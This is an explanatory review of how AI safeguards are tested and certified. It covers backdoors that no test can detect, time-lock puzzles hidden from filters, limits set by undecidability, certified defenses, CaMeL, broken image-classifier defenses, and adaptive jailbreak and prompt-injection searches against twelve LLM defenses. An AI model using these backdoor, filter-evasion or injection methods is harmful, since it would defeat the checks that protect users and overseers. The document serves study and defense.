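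A new attack method breaks both assumptions. Jones and colleagues' 100,000 queries about each substance came from one model following one set of instructions, and an attacker may send something that this model would practically never write. There is no reason to expect the new prompts' elicitation probabilities to fall on the old line. The developer can sample the new attack and fit another line only after somebody has invented it.

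Forecasts of repeated attempts have the same weakness. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from earlier failures, and Biroli excludes attacks that revise a prompt step by step. So their forecasts are probably too low for an attacker such as GPT-Red, which revises its prompts after each reply.

Wu and Hilton suggest getting around the problem with a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive. Even a tiny estimated failure rate would then show that a dangerous input exists. But if the distribution were spread evenly over the 10^250 possible strings of 50 tokens, each string would be far rarer than the one-in-a-billion outputs in their experiments.

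Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only changes in the number of queries and that real attackers may adapt. But they argue that for many risks, past queries should be a reasonable guide to future ones. This is most plausible when nobody is trying to cause the failure. In another experiment, they generated 100,000 sets of instructions assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary roles, such as a sales or medical assistant, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or similarly undesirable answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, though answers to such questions may not predict what a model does in practice.

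They also point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. Forecasts can help direct the search. When Jones and colleagues used them to decide which of two models should write the attacks, they chose correctly 63 percent of the time, and 79 percent of the time when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

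Forecasts are also useful against attackers who keep resending a known jailbreak. With the invented curve above, a developer could calculate that a limit of ten attempts per request would hold the success rate to 10 percent, provided attackers couldn't get around it by opening more accounts. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts from live traffic, so that the developer can see the elicitation probability rising before a failure occurs. This would catch gradual changes in how people use a model, but not a new jailbreak that works on the first attempt.

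## Proofs of what can and cannot be certified

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, so in principle it could rule out the new jailbreaks that sampling and forecasting miss. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some defenses. Others have proved that such guarantees are impossible under certain assumptions, which people often leave out when they repeat the results.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

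In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier works well, but the company secretly plants a backdoor in it that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

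The simplest version uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The company adds a signature checker to the finished classifier. The checker treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally on them. When an application does contain one, the checker overrides the classifier's decision and approves the loan.

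The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The bank could run any feasible number of black-box tests, including adaptive ones, and get the same results as it would from the original, even though every application has a slightly changed version that defeats the altered classifier.

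A bank that read the code might notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built a second backdoor, for a simple type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with those numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can detect this backdoor, even with access to all the weights and training data. However, anyone who sees an application before and after the change can work out the key, so this backdoor is easier to steal. Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and leave open whether something similar would survive the longer training that most neural networks undergo.

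Someone has to build these backdoors on purpose, because honest training would almost never produce a working signature checker. The theorems therefore don't show how often ordinary models have failures too rare to find. An attacker without the key can't use the signature backdoor, for the same reason that testers can't find it. The jailbreaks that outsiders discover by trial and error are not hidden this well, so a good red team might find them first.

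The result matters more to people who rely on a model someone else trained, such as a company that builds on a downloaded one. No number of black-box tests can certify the model's worst case without some evidence about how it was made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove it had followed an agreed procedure with random numbers the client supplied. That would take extra computation, and it wouldn't help a client who needs the trainer's expertise to design the procedure.

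### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) applies cryptography to language models and their filters. Its main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that is much faster than the model finishes too soon to solve it.

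A block of random digits in a prompt would look suspicious, so the attacker hides the puzzle in ordinary text. A text generator normally uses random numbers to pick its words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle, and the model works backward from the words to recover the puzzle. The filter can't distinguish the prompt from harmless text by the same generator, so it can't block one without blocking the other.

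The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide such a puzzle, and that the filter is much faster than the model and can't see its internal workings. Many safeguard classifiers meet the speed condition because developers want them to use little compute, though probes do use the model's internals. The theorem proves only that *some* model exists that no such filter can protect. Ball and colleagues constructed that model for the proof and admit that its behavior is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts in which thieves took over $60 million through a flaw that had seemed theoretical.

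They prove a similar result for output filters, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. They note that such filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. The theorem therefore concerns answers that are hard to judge, such as a long business plan that subtly excludes certain clients, rather than much easier cases such as a readable recipe for a nerve agent.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

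Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues far more broadly in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that for every finite set of guardrails there is a prompt that defeats it. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and in June NIST announced it as a mathematical proof that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The argument runs as follows:

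1. A policy blocks some set of prompts. If prompts can be any length, this set is infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy also blocks.
2. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a blocked prompt. There are finitely many programs of *n* bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
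3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some *x*. Someone could then write a program that searches all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and outputs that *x*.
4. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. (A million takes 20.) If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. But it outputs *x*, so the statement that the checker accepted is false.
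5. A reliable checker therefore never accepts such a proof, although the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

These steps are essentially Chaitin's theorem, and they are sound. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, and a guardrail can block *x* without that information. *x* also comes from the prompts that the policy already blocks, so the argument never produces a prompt that gets through.

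All five steps of Vassilev's proof apply to a policy of blocking every prompt that contains the word "bomb", yet a program can enforce that policy perfectly by searching for the word. The policy is a bad one, since an attacker can use another word, but the proof doesn't address whether a policy is well chosen. A filter that blocks every prompt is also a finite guardrail that no prompt defeats.

Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. If the set of prompts is finite and each has a correct verdict, a table of those verdicts would be a perfect finite guardrail. The table would be too large to build or store, as Vassilev's own figures on prompt lengths show, but this obstacle is practical and does not follow from Gödel's theorems.

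Vassilev may still be right about today's chatbots, but the evidence for that is the record of successful attacks, and the proof adds little to it. Even a valid proof that a working prompt exists would not show whether anyone could find it in a practical amount of time. Vassilev accepts that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack, and recommends making new attacks too expensive to find.

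### Where undecidability does apply

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a narrower result that does concern the guard's verdicts. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. If a model can produce any string of any length, a perfect guard, meaning one that makes no mistakes, exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly classify every string. The main idea is that a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm.

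Some natural policies are undecidable, such as one that forbids any program that would delete a user's files. For any program, it is possible to write a second one that runs the first and deletes the files if the first one finishes. To judge the second program, a guard must determine whether the first one stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and any guard that blocks all the forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

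Amer and colleagues are careful about what this leaves open. Real models stop at some maximum length, so a perfect guard exists in principle, though it may be impossible to build in practice. Infinitely many mistakes can also be very rare. For any distribution of outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs as seldom as you like. It has the right verdicts for a finite list of common outputs and blocks everything else. (An attacker can still steer the model toward outputs that are rare in ordinary use.)

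The theorem covers harm done through a reader only if the reader carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person does, so the theorem does not show that recognizing dangerous answers given to people is undecidable.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion for agents, which are models that can write and run programs. In their basic example, an agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, an agent's safety becomes decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. This result concerns the hardest cases, and an agent designed to be easy to check could avoid them.

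### Certificates against small changes

Positive results usually assume a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and takes the most common label. Two similar inputs have nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so the share of copies given each label can't differ much.

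Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact limit for normally distributed noise in 2019. With two possible verdicts, if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning verdict has a share *p* of the votes, no change to the input smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can reverse the verdict. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so a share of 84 percent protects against changes up to about σ, and 99.9 percent against changes up to about 3σ. The defender has to estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate also comes with a confidence level.

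The guarantee holds whatever is inside the classifier, so smoothing can neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that smoothing works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be. A dishonest trainer who knows the noise level σ can design a backdoor that needs larger changes than the guarantee covers. The defender could add more noise, but that makes the classifier less accurate on honest inputs. The certificate also shows only that small changes won't reverse the verdict, not that the verdict is correct.

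Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies a similar idea to text. Some jailbreaks append a string of meaningless tokens to a harmful request. The defense removes tokens from the end one at a time, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more tokens than the defense removes, one of the versions is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter would have caught that request on its own.

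This protection depends on how well the filter catches plain harmful requests. If it misses 10 percent of them, the certificate covers only the other 90 percent. Harmless prompts are also more likely to set off a false alarm, because the filter checks many versions of each prompt. If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, removing up to 20 tokens takes only 21 checks. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, a 100-token prompt with up to three insertions needs about 167,000 checks.

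Neither guarantee covers rewording. If an attacker translates a request into Welsh, erasing words cannot recover the English original. Counting changed words doesn't help either, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Adversarial training has the same problem with text.

Certificates for training data use the same approach. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a system that splits human preference data into 20 parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every token. A corrupted example affects only the models trained on it, so a limited number of corrupted examples can't overturn a large enough majority. In one test, the method certified the first token of 95 percent of answers against a poisoning budget of one, but only 46 percent against a budget of nine. The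 certificate doesn't cover an attacker who changes the prompt instead of the training data.

### Verifying a guardrail classifier

In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to avoid having to define when two texts are similar. They worked with a classifier's last internal representation, a list of numbers that summarizes the whole prompt. The classifier's final step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

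Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each one and drew a box around the resulting points. The lowest score in a box is always at a corner, which they could find by choosing the lowest-scoring value for each coordinate separately. If that corner scores above the threshold, the classifier provably blocks everything in the box.

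No box passed with any of the classifiers. This result has limited value because some of the prompts used to draw the boxes scored as low as 0.002, and an ordinary test on the same 10,000 prompts would have revealed those misses. A failing corner also may not correspond to any real text, and there is no way to turn it back into a prompt.

The researchers then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same points, and calculated the share of each distribution that scores above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage. They used a standard threshold that balances misses against false alarms, and a strict one low enough to catch all 100 toxic prompts in a separate test that also included 100 harmless prompts.

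| | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts caught, standard threshold | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Certified coverage, standard threshold | 90% | 80% | 55% |
| Certified coverage, strict threshold | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Harmless prompts blocked, strict threshold | 83 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 59 of 100 |

BERT's perfect coverage comes from a threshold that blocks most of the harmless prompts. At the standard threshold, its coverage is 55 percent, far below its catch rate in the test. Either the 100 test prompts were unusually easy, or a single bell curve describes BERT's toxic prompts poorly, in which case the 55 percent reflects the poor fit more than the classifier's performance.

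All these figures depend on the model of the harmful region, which comes from known toxic prompts. Llama's box enclosed only 23 percent of the toxic prompts that the researchers held back when drawing it. A jailbreak could work by giving a harmful request a representation outside the region, where no certificate applies. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they verified only the final step of each classifier, and that no certificate covers kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 prompts, such as help with weapons.

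### Limiting what a system can do

Stronger guarantees are possible when the harm is an action that a system can block. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions perfectly if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. The monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do, because it can block a forbidden action, such as deleting files, when the program attempts it.

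CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses this approach against prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a colleague's address in some meeting notes and send her a document. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address, but it can't use any tools. A separate, conventional program runs the steps, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against rules written in advance.

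If an attacker plants "send all files to this address" in the notes, the text may mislead the second model, but that model cannot add a step to the program. The planted text could still make it extract the wrong address. A rule can block sending the document there, for instance by allowing only recipients who already have access to it. The protection therefore depends on good rules, and it doesn't stop planted text from making a summary false.

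CaMeL can do this because it has a trusted user whose instructions it can separate from everyone else's text. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the program would carry out the attacker's request. The harm is also usually in the answer itself, and a chatbot has to be able to send text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that must stop forbidden text faces the same classification problem as a guard. Controlling actions becomes useful again if the harm requires a later, observable step, such as an order for synthetic DNA.

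### Sets defined in advance

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which is about the reliability of multi-stage systems, a certificate must state a lower bound on reliability, the assumptions behind it, and a scope that specifies the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of the system. The certificate doesn't apply outside that scope, so even a model upgrade requires a new one.

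The other certificates also have a scope that someone could define before any attack: a maximum distance, a number of added tokens, a region around known prompts or a list of forbidden actions. Nobody has a comparable definition of every way to ask for help with a dangerous pathogen. A developer can certify a safeguard against some of these requests, but an attacker who reads the certificate will know to try others.

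## The earlier record with image classifiers

Most defenses come without a proof, so researchers have to judge them by attacking them. They have done this longest with image classifiers. In 2013, two groups showed that they could alter a picture so slightly that people would hardly notice, but a neural network would mislabel it. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an attacker can often reduce classifiers' accuracy to random guessing, even where they outperform people.

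The standard attack needs white-box access. It starts from the classifier's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attack program moves every pixel a small step α in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from the original, and repeats this up to several thousand times:

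new *x* = clip(*x* + α × sign(gradient of the loss)).

The clip step keeps the change to each pixel within the threat model's limit. A common limit is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label these images correctly had failed, and some researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its parameters.

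The first attack was not designed to evade the detectors, but it was stronger than the ones their designers had used. Six of the ten detectors performed much worse against it. For example, one detector had caught 99 percent of altered images from older attacks. It caught 81 percent from the stronger attack, and only by also rejecting 28 percent of normal images.

To simulate a fully informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner wrote a new loss function for each detector, so that the attack program searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. One detector of altered handwritten digits had caught 98.5 percent of attacks not designed to evade it. The informed attack evaded it every time, and had to change the images only 10 percent more than an attack with no detector to evade. Hiding the detector's parameters hardly helped. When Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of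 it on different data and attacked the copy, 98 percent of the resulting images also fooled the original.

Another detector relied on what looked like a basic statistical difference between normal and altered images. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the borders of the digit images, which are almost always blank in normal images but which the usual attacks happened to mark faintly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Even on digits, an attacker could evade the detector by avoiding the kinds of change it detected.

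The detector that did best runs the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and rejects an image if the answers vary. It still caught 60 percent of the altered images in the first attack designed with knowledge of how it worked. Carlini and Wagner found that their loss function was hard to optimize and replaced it with one that rewarded fooling many randomized copies at once. The new attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, it had to alter images about five times as much as an attack on an undefended classifier, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only detector that was "not completely broken". If they had stopped after their first adaptive attack, they would have reported a much stronger defense.

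### Obscured gradients

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers but offered no proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on obscured gradients, which deprived the attack program of a useful gradient but left the classifier as easy to fool as before.

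A gradient attack uses the gradient, or slope, of a classifier's error to find small changes to an image that increase the error. A defense can make the gradient zero almost everywhere and still leave the classifier just as easy to fool. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A brightness of 0.67 gives the same row, so a change that small has no effect and the gradient is zero.

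To get around this, Athalye and colleagues calculated the classifier's answer with the real encoding, but replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many rounds still moves the image toward a misclassification. This attack reduced accuracy to zero, from the 50 percent the designers had reported under their own attack.

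Two other kinds of obscured gradient needed different repairs:

- Some defenses add randomness, so the gradient from a single run points in a misleading direction. One randomly switched off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it with a single step along the gradient. Averaging the gradient over ten runs at every step reduced its accuracy to zero.
- Others pass the image through a very long calculation, in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. One such defense "cleaned" each image before classifying it and claimed 46 percent accuracy. The attackers skipped the cleaning when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy fell to 9 percent.

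Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven defenses as completely circumvented and one as partly circumvented. The six include two that retained 5 and 9 percent accuracy. The designers of one of the six had said they didn't intend their detection method as a defense. The attack on the seventh succeeded 45 percent of the time.

The original test results often contained signs that the attacks were not working properly. With extra training, thermometer encoding seemed to keep 80 percent accuracy against a white-box attack, but a black-box attack, using images made to fool a different classifier, reduced its accuracy to 67 percent. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have been faulty. Another sign is an attack that fails even when it may change the image without limit, since it could then replace the picture altogether.

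### Thirteen defenses from papers that knew better

Designers learned from these studies. Almost none of the papers in the 2017 study had tried a strong adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether these better-tested defenses were really robust. They chose thirteen from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past all of them, at least in part. (Three of the thirteen papers had no explicit adaptive attack.)

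The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images for six of the defenses. The rows aren't comparable because the conditions differ. For example, the test in the third row allowed changes only a third as large as those in the other rows.

| What the defense does | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer* | 50% | 0.2% |
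| Combines classifiers using an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Combines deliberately different classifiers | 48% | 0% |
| Averages over mixtures with other images* | about 57% | 44% |
| Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image* | 50% | 32% |
| Trains a separate detector for each label* | 55% | 37% |

*Includes adversarial training.

Some of these attacks took little ingenuity. The designers of the third defense had run several standard attacks, but for only ten rounds each. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48 to 26 percent. It fell to 20 percent with 50 rounds and to 10 percent with 250. Three attempts per image reduced it to 7 percent. They then switched to an attack that starts from a wrongly labeled image and works back toward the original. This reduced accuracy to 5 percent, and to zero after a few repetitions.

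Much of the apparent strength of the defense with the error-correcting code came from a programming accident. The program in effect took an exponential and then the logarithm of the result, which changes nothing mathematically but makes the gradient numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the redundant steps and used a more stable loss function, most of the protection disappeared.

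In other cases, the designers had made their own attacks too complicated. One attack optimized for four goals at once and probably achieved only the first. Another used an objective that could improve without the classifier's answer ever changing. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected the defense in this second case to resist them, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right".

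In all three studies, a typical defense stopped the search its designers had used to test it. The images that fooled the classifier still existed, and a modest change to the search found them again. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. A defense that survives a fixed set of attacks may therefore be strong, or it may just happen to interfere with those attacks. A standard testing program can't distinguish the two cases. AutoAttack, the best such program at the time, had been tried on four of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. On two of them it only partly succeeded, while their attacks succeeded completely.

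### What held up

The two defenses in the 2018 study that didn't obscure gradients both used adversarial training, or training on attacked images. The better one came from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Athalye and colleagues attacked it and couldn't refute its designers' claims. The defense kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.031, and over 70 percent with changes half that size.

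This was a real improvement, since the same attacks reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy to about zero. But an attacker could still defeat the best defense in the study more than half the time with changes that people can barely see. For comparison, an ordinary classifier labels about 95 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The protection also applied mainly to the kind of change used in training. A classifier trained against small changes to every pixel had only limited protection against attacks constrained in another way, such as by the total change across the image. Adversarial training was hard to apply to ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs.

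Adversarial training works only as well as the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, but the encoding weakened the attack used to train the model. Under the better attack, the combination's accuracy fell from 80 to 30 percent, well below the roughly 50 percent that adversarial training achieved alone. The first defense in the table ended up with almost no robustness.

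The last three defenses in the table kept a fair amount of accuracy under attack, but most of it seems to have come from adversarial training. The fourth defense mixes images, but its classifier already had 42.5 percent accuracy under attack without mixing, so mixing added about one point at most. The fifth and sixth were less robust than ordinary adversarial training. Some of the other ideas may still have merit. For example, the method that deletes and reconstructs pixels kept about 15 percent accuracy without adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues thought some of this robustness was real.

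### From images to text

We can't tell from these studies what share of all published defenses would fail. The 2018 study is the best guide, because it covered every qualifying defense at one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. Carlini also took part in all three studies, and few attackers have his experience. But the results themselves are solid, as the designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

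A designer who stops testing as soon as an attack fails can't tell a strong defense from a badly tuned attack. This basic mistake applies to chatbots as much as to image classifiers. The detailed results from image research are harder to apply to chatbots, because researchers working on images had two advantages that are missing for text.

Research on attacks against image classifiers had a precise definition of an allowed change. If someone turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct, so the rules required the altered image to stay close to the original. Resisting small changes never proved that a classifier was secure, but it gave everyone the same test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that no similar limit makes sense for jailbreaks. A model should never give seriously harmful help, whatever the prompt, so every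 possible prompt is a legitimate attack.

The other advantage was a strong attack program that needed little compute. On images, simple gradient searches broke defenses far more effectively than any person could. Nasr and colleagues describe the equivalent programs for text as slow, compute-intensive and often worse than expert humans. One well-known program uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to write a 20-token suffix. When such a program fails to break a language model, the failure is much weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for an image classifier. Developers also find it harder to repeat the one approach that held up on images, because it required a strong attack at every step of training. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red suggests that a strong automated attacker for text is possible but takes far more compute.

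Rando and colleagues conclude that security problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems, which researchers had failed to solve in a decade of work. They warn that another decade may bring no meaningful progress. They argue from case studies of how the problems have changed, not from direct measurements of progress. Their argument is most convincing on evaluation. Anyone could check whether an image was labeled wrongly, but text is usually judged by another language model, and a defense that filters answers with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

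Judges that count harmless answers as successful attacks can also make a defense look weaker than it is, so reports that a defense has failed need checking too. Checking them is hard because, as Rando and colleagues note, people without specialist knowledge struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work.

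## Experiments on language model defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defenses for language models, as Tramèr and colleagues had done with defenses for image classifiers. The papers introducing most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. The fourteen authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich, Northeastern University and three smaller organizations. USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

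### An attacker with plenty of computing power

Nasr and colleagues considered three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs, and black-box with only the final answer. At every level, they assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. They accepted that a defense can rely on attacks needing too much computation, as encryption does, but only if the amount needed is beyond current technology. A defense that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

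Their attacks all follow the same loop, which is to propose a text, score the system's response, keep the most promising texts and revise them. They come in four families:

- gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate which tokens to change;
- reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding its more successful attempts;
- search has a language model rewrite earlier attempts and keeps the best versions;
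- human red-teaming leaves the writing and revising to people.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the attacking model first received the part of the designers' paper that explained the defense. It then ran 32 separate sessions on each test case, with five tries per session. The search program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate eight new versions of an attack at a time and could query its target up to 800 times per case. A second model graded each response from 1 to 10, which let the program identify failed attacks that had nearly succeeded.

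For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. This is a fair way to test whether a particular defense holds up, because a real attacker also picks the method that suits the target. It would be a poor way to rank defenses, though, and Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates aren't comparable across defenses, partly because they followed each defense's own test procedure.

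### Prompts, training and filters

Prompting defenses add instructions around the text a model reads. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an attacker plants text in places such as calendar entries and messages. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but the search program succeeded on more than 95 percent of test cases.

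The 1 percent figure makes Spotlighting look more effective than it is. It matches the result for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection, on which the same fixed attack succeeded only 5 percent of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has no such training, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate only from 30 to 28 percent, so it offered little protection even against an attack that wasn't adapted to it.

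A third prompting defense, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks with a protective prompt optimized using known and automated attacks. A reinforcement learning attack got past it on 98 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and a gradient attack did so on 96 percent.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. The attacks on Circuit Breakers succeeded on 100 percent of HarmBench requests, and those on StruQ succeeded in every case. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the search program succeeded 96 percent of the time. The training slowed the search down, however. Its successful attacks typically took 37 queries against MetaSecAlign, compared with 14 against the ordinary Llama model it was built on.

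The remaining defenses, apart from the two that rely on a secret, are detectors that check text for planted instructions. The table gives AgentDojo results for the detectors and the two prompting defenses. The attack columns show the share of test cases in which an attack worked.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
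|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 percent, so part of its strength may come from blocking so much. Nasr and colleagues doubt it would keep its advantage if it were tuned to raise only an acceptable number of false alarms. They report that combining several detectors didn't stop their attacks either, though they think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

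GPT-5 Mini was the hardest model to attack. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defense, so the undefended model would have scored as perfectly on a static test as every defense in the table. The search still succeeded in 75 percent of cases against the undefended model. Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced that to just under half, which is an improvement if it holds up in repeated runs. Nasr and colleagues believe they could reach a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini by running several searches per case, but they didn't try this.

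### How far these results reach

The search attack does not depend much on the assumption of unlimited computing power. Across all the models and defenses, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. These medians exclude failed searches, and each query also required running the attacking model. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. An amateur with a subscription could afford that many, but reinforcement learning takes far more.

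A real attacker may find feedback harder to get than computing power. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can read its answers, as the search program could, but usually can't see a detector's confidence scores. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox doesn't see how the stranger's assistant reacts, and would have to practice on another copy of the system.

The researchers tested only two of the twelve defenses, Circuit Breakers and RPO, against harmful requests from a user, and the other ten against prompt injection. This is a larger limitation for anyone interested in misuse. A model facing a jailbreak can refuse, but a model facing a prompt injection has to ignore the planted text and still finish the user's task. Circuit Breakers and RPO failed as badly as the rest, but two defenses are a small sample of misuse safeguards.

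Most of the twelve defenses were also research prototypes, and the researchers mainly attacked them one at a time. Model Armor is a commercial product and PromptGuard comes from Meta, but none of the twelve is the full set of classifiers, account checks and monitoring that protects a commercial chatbot.

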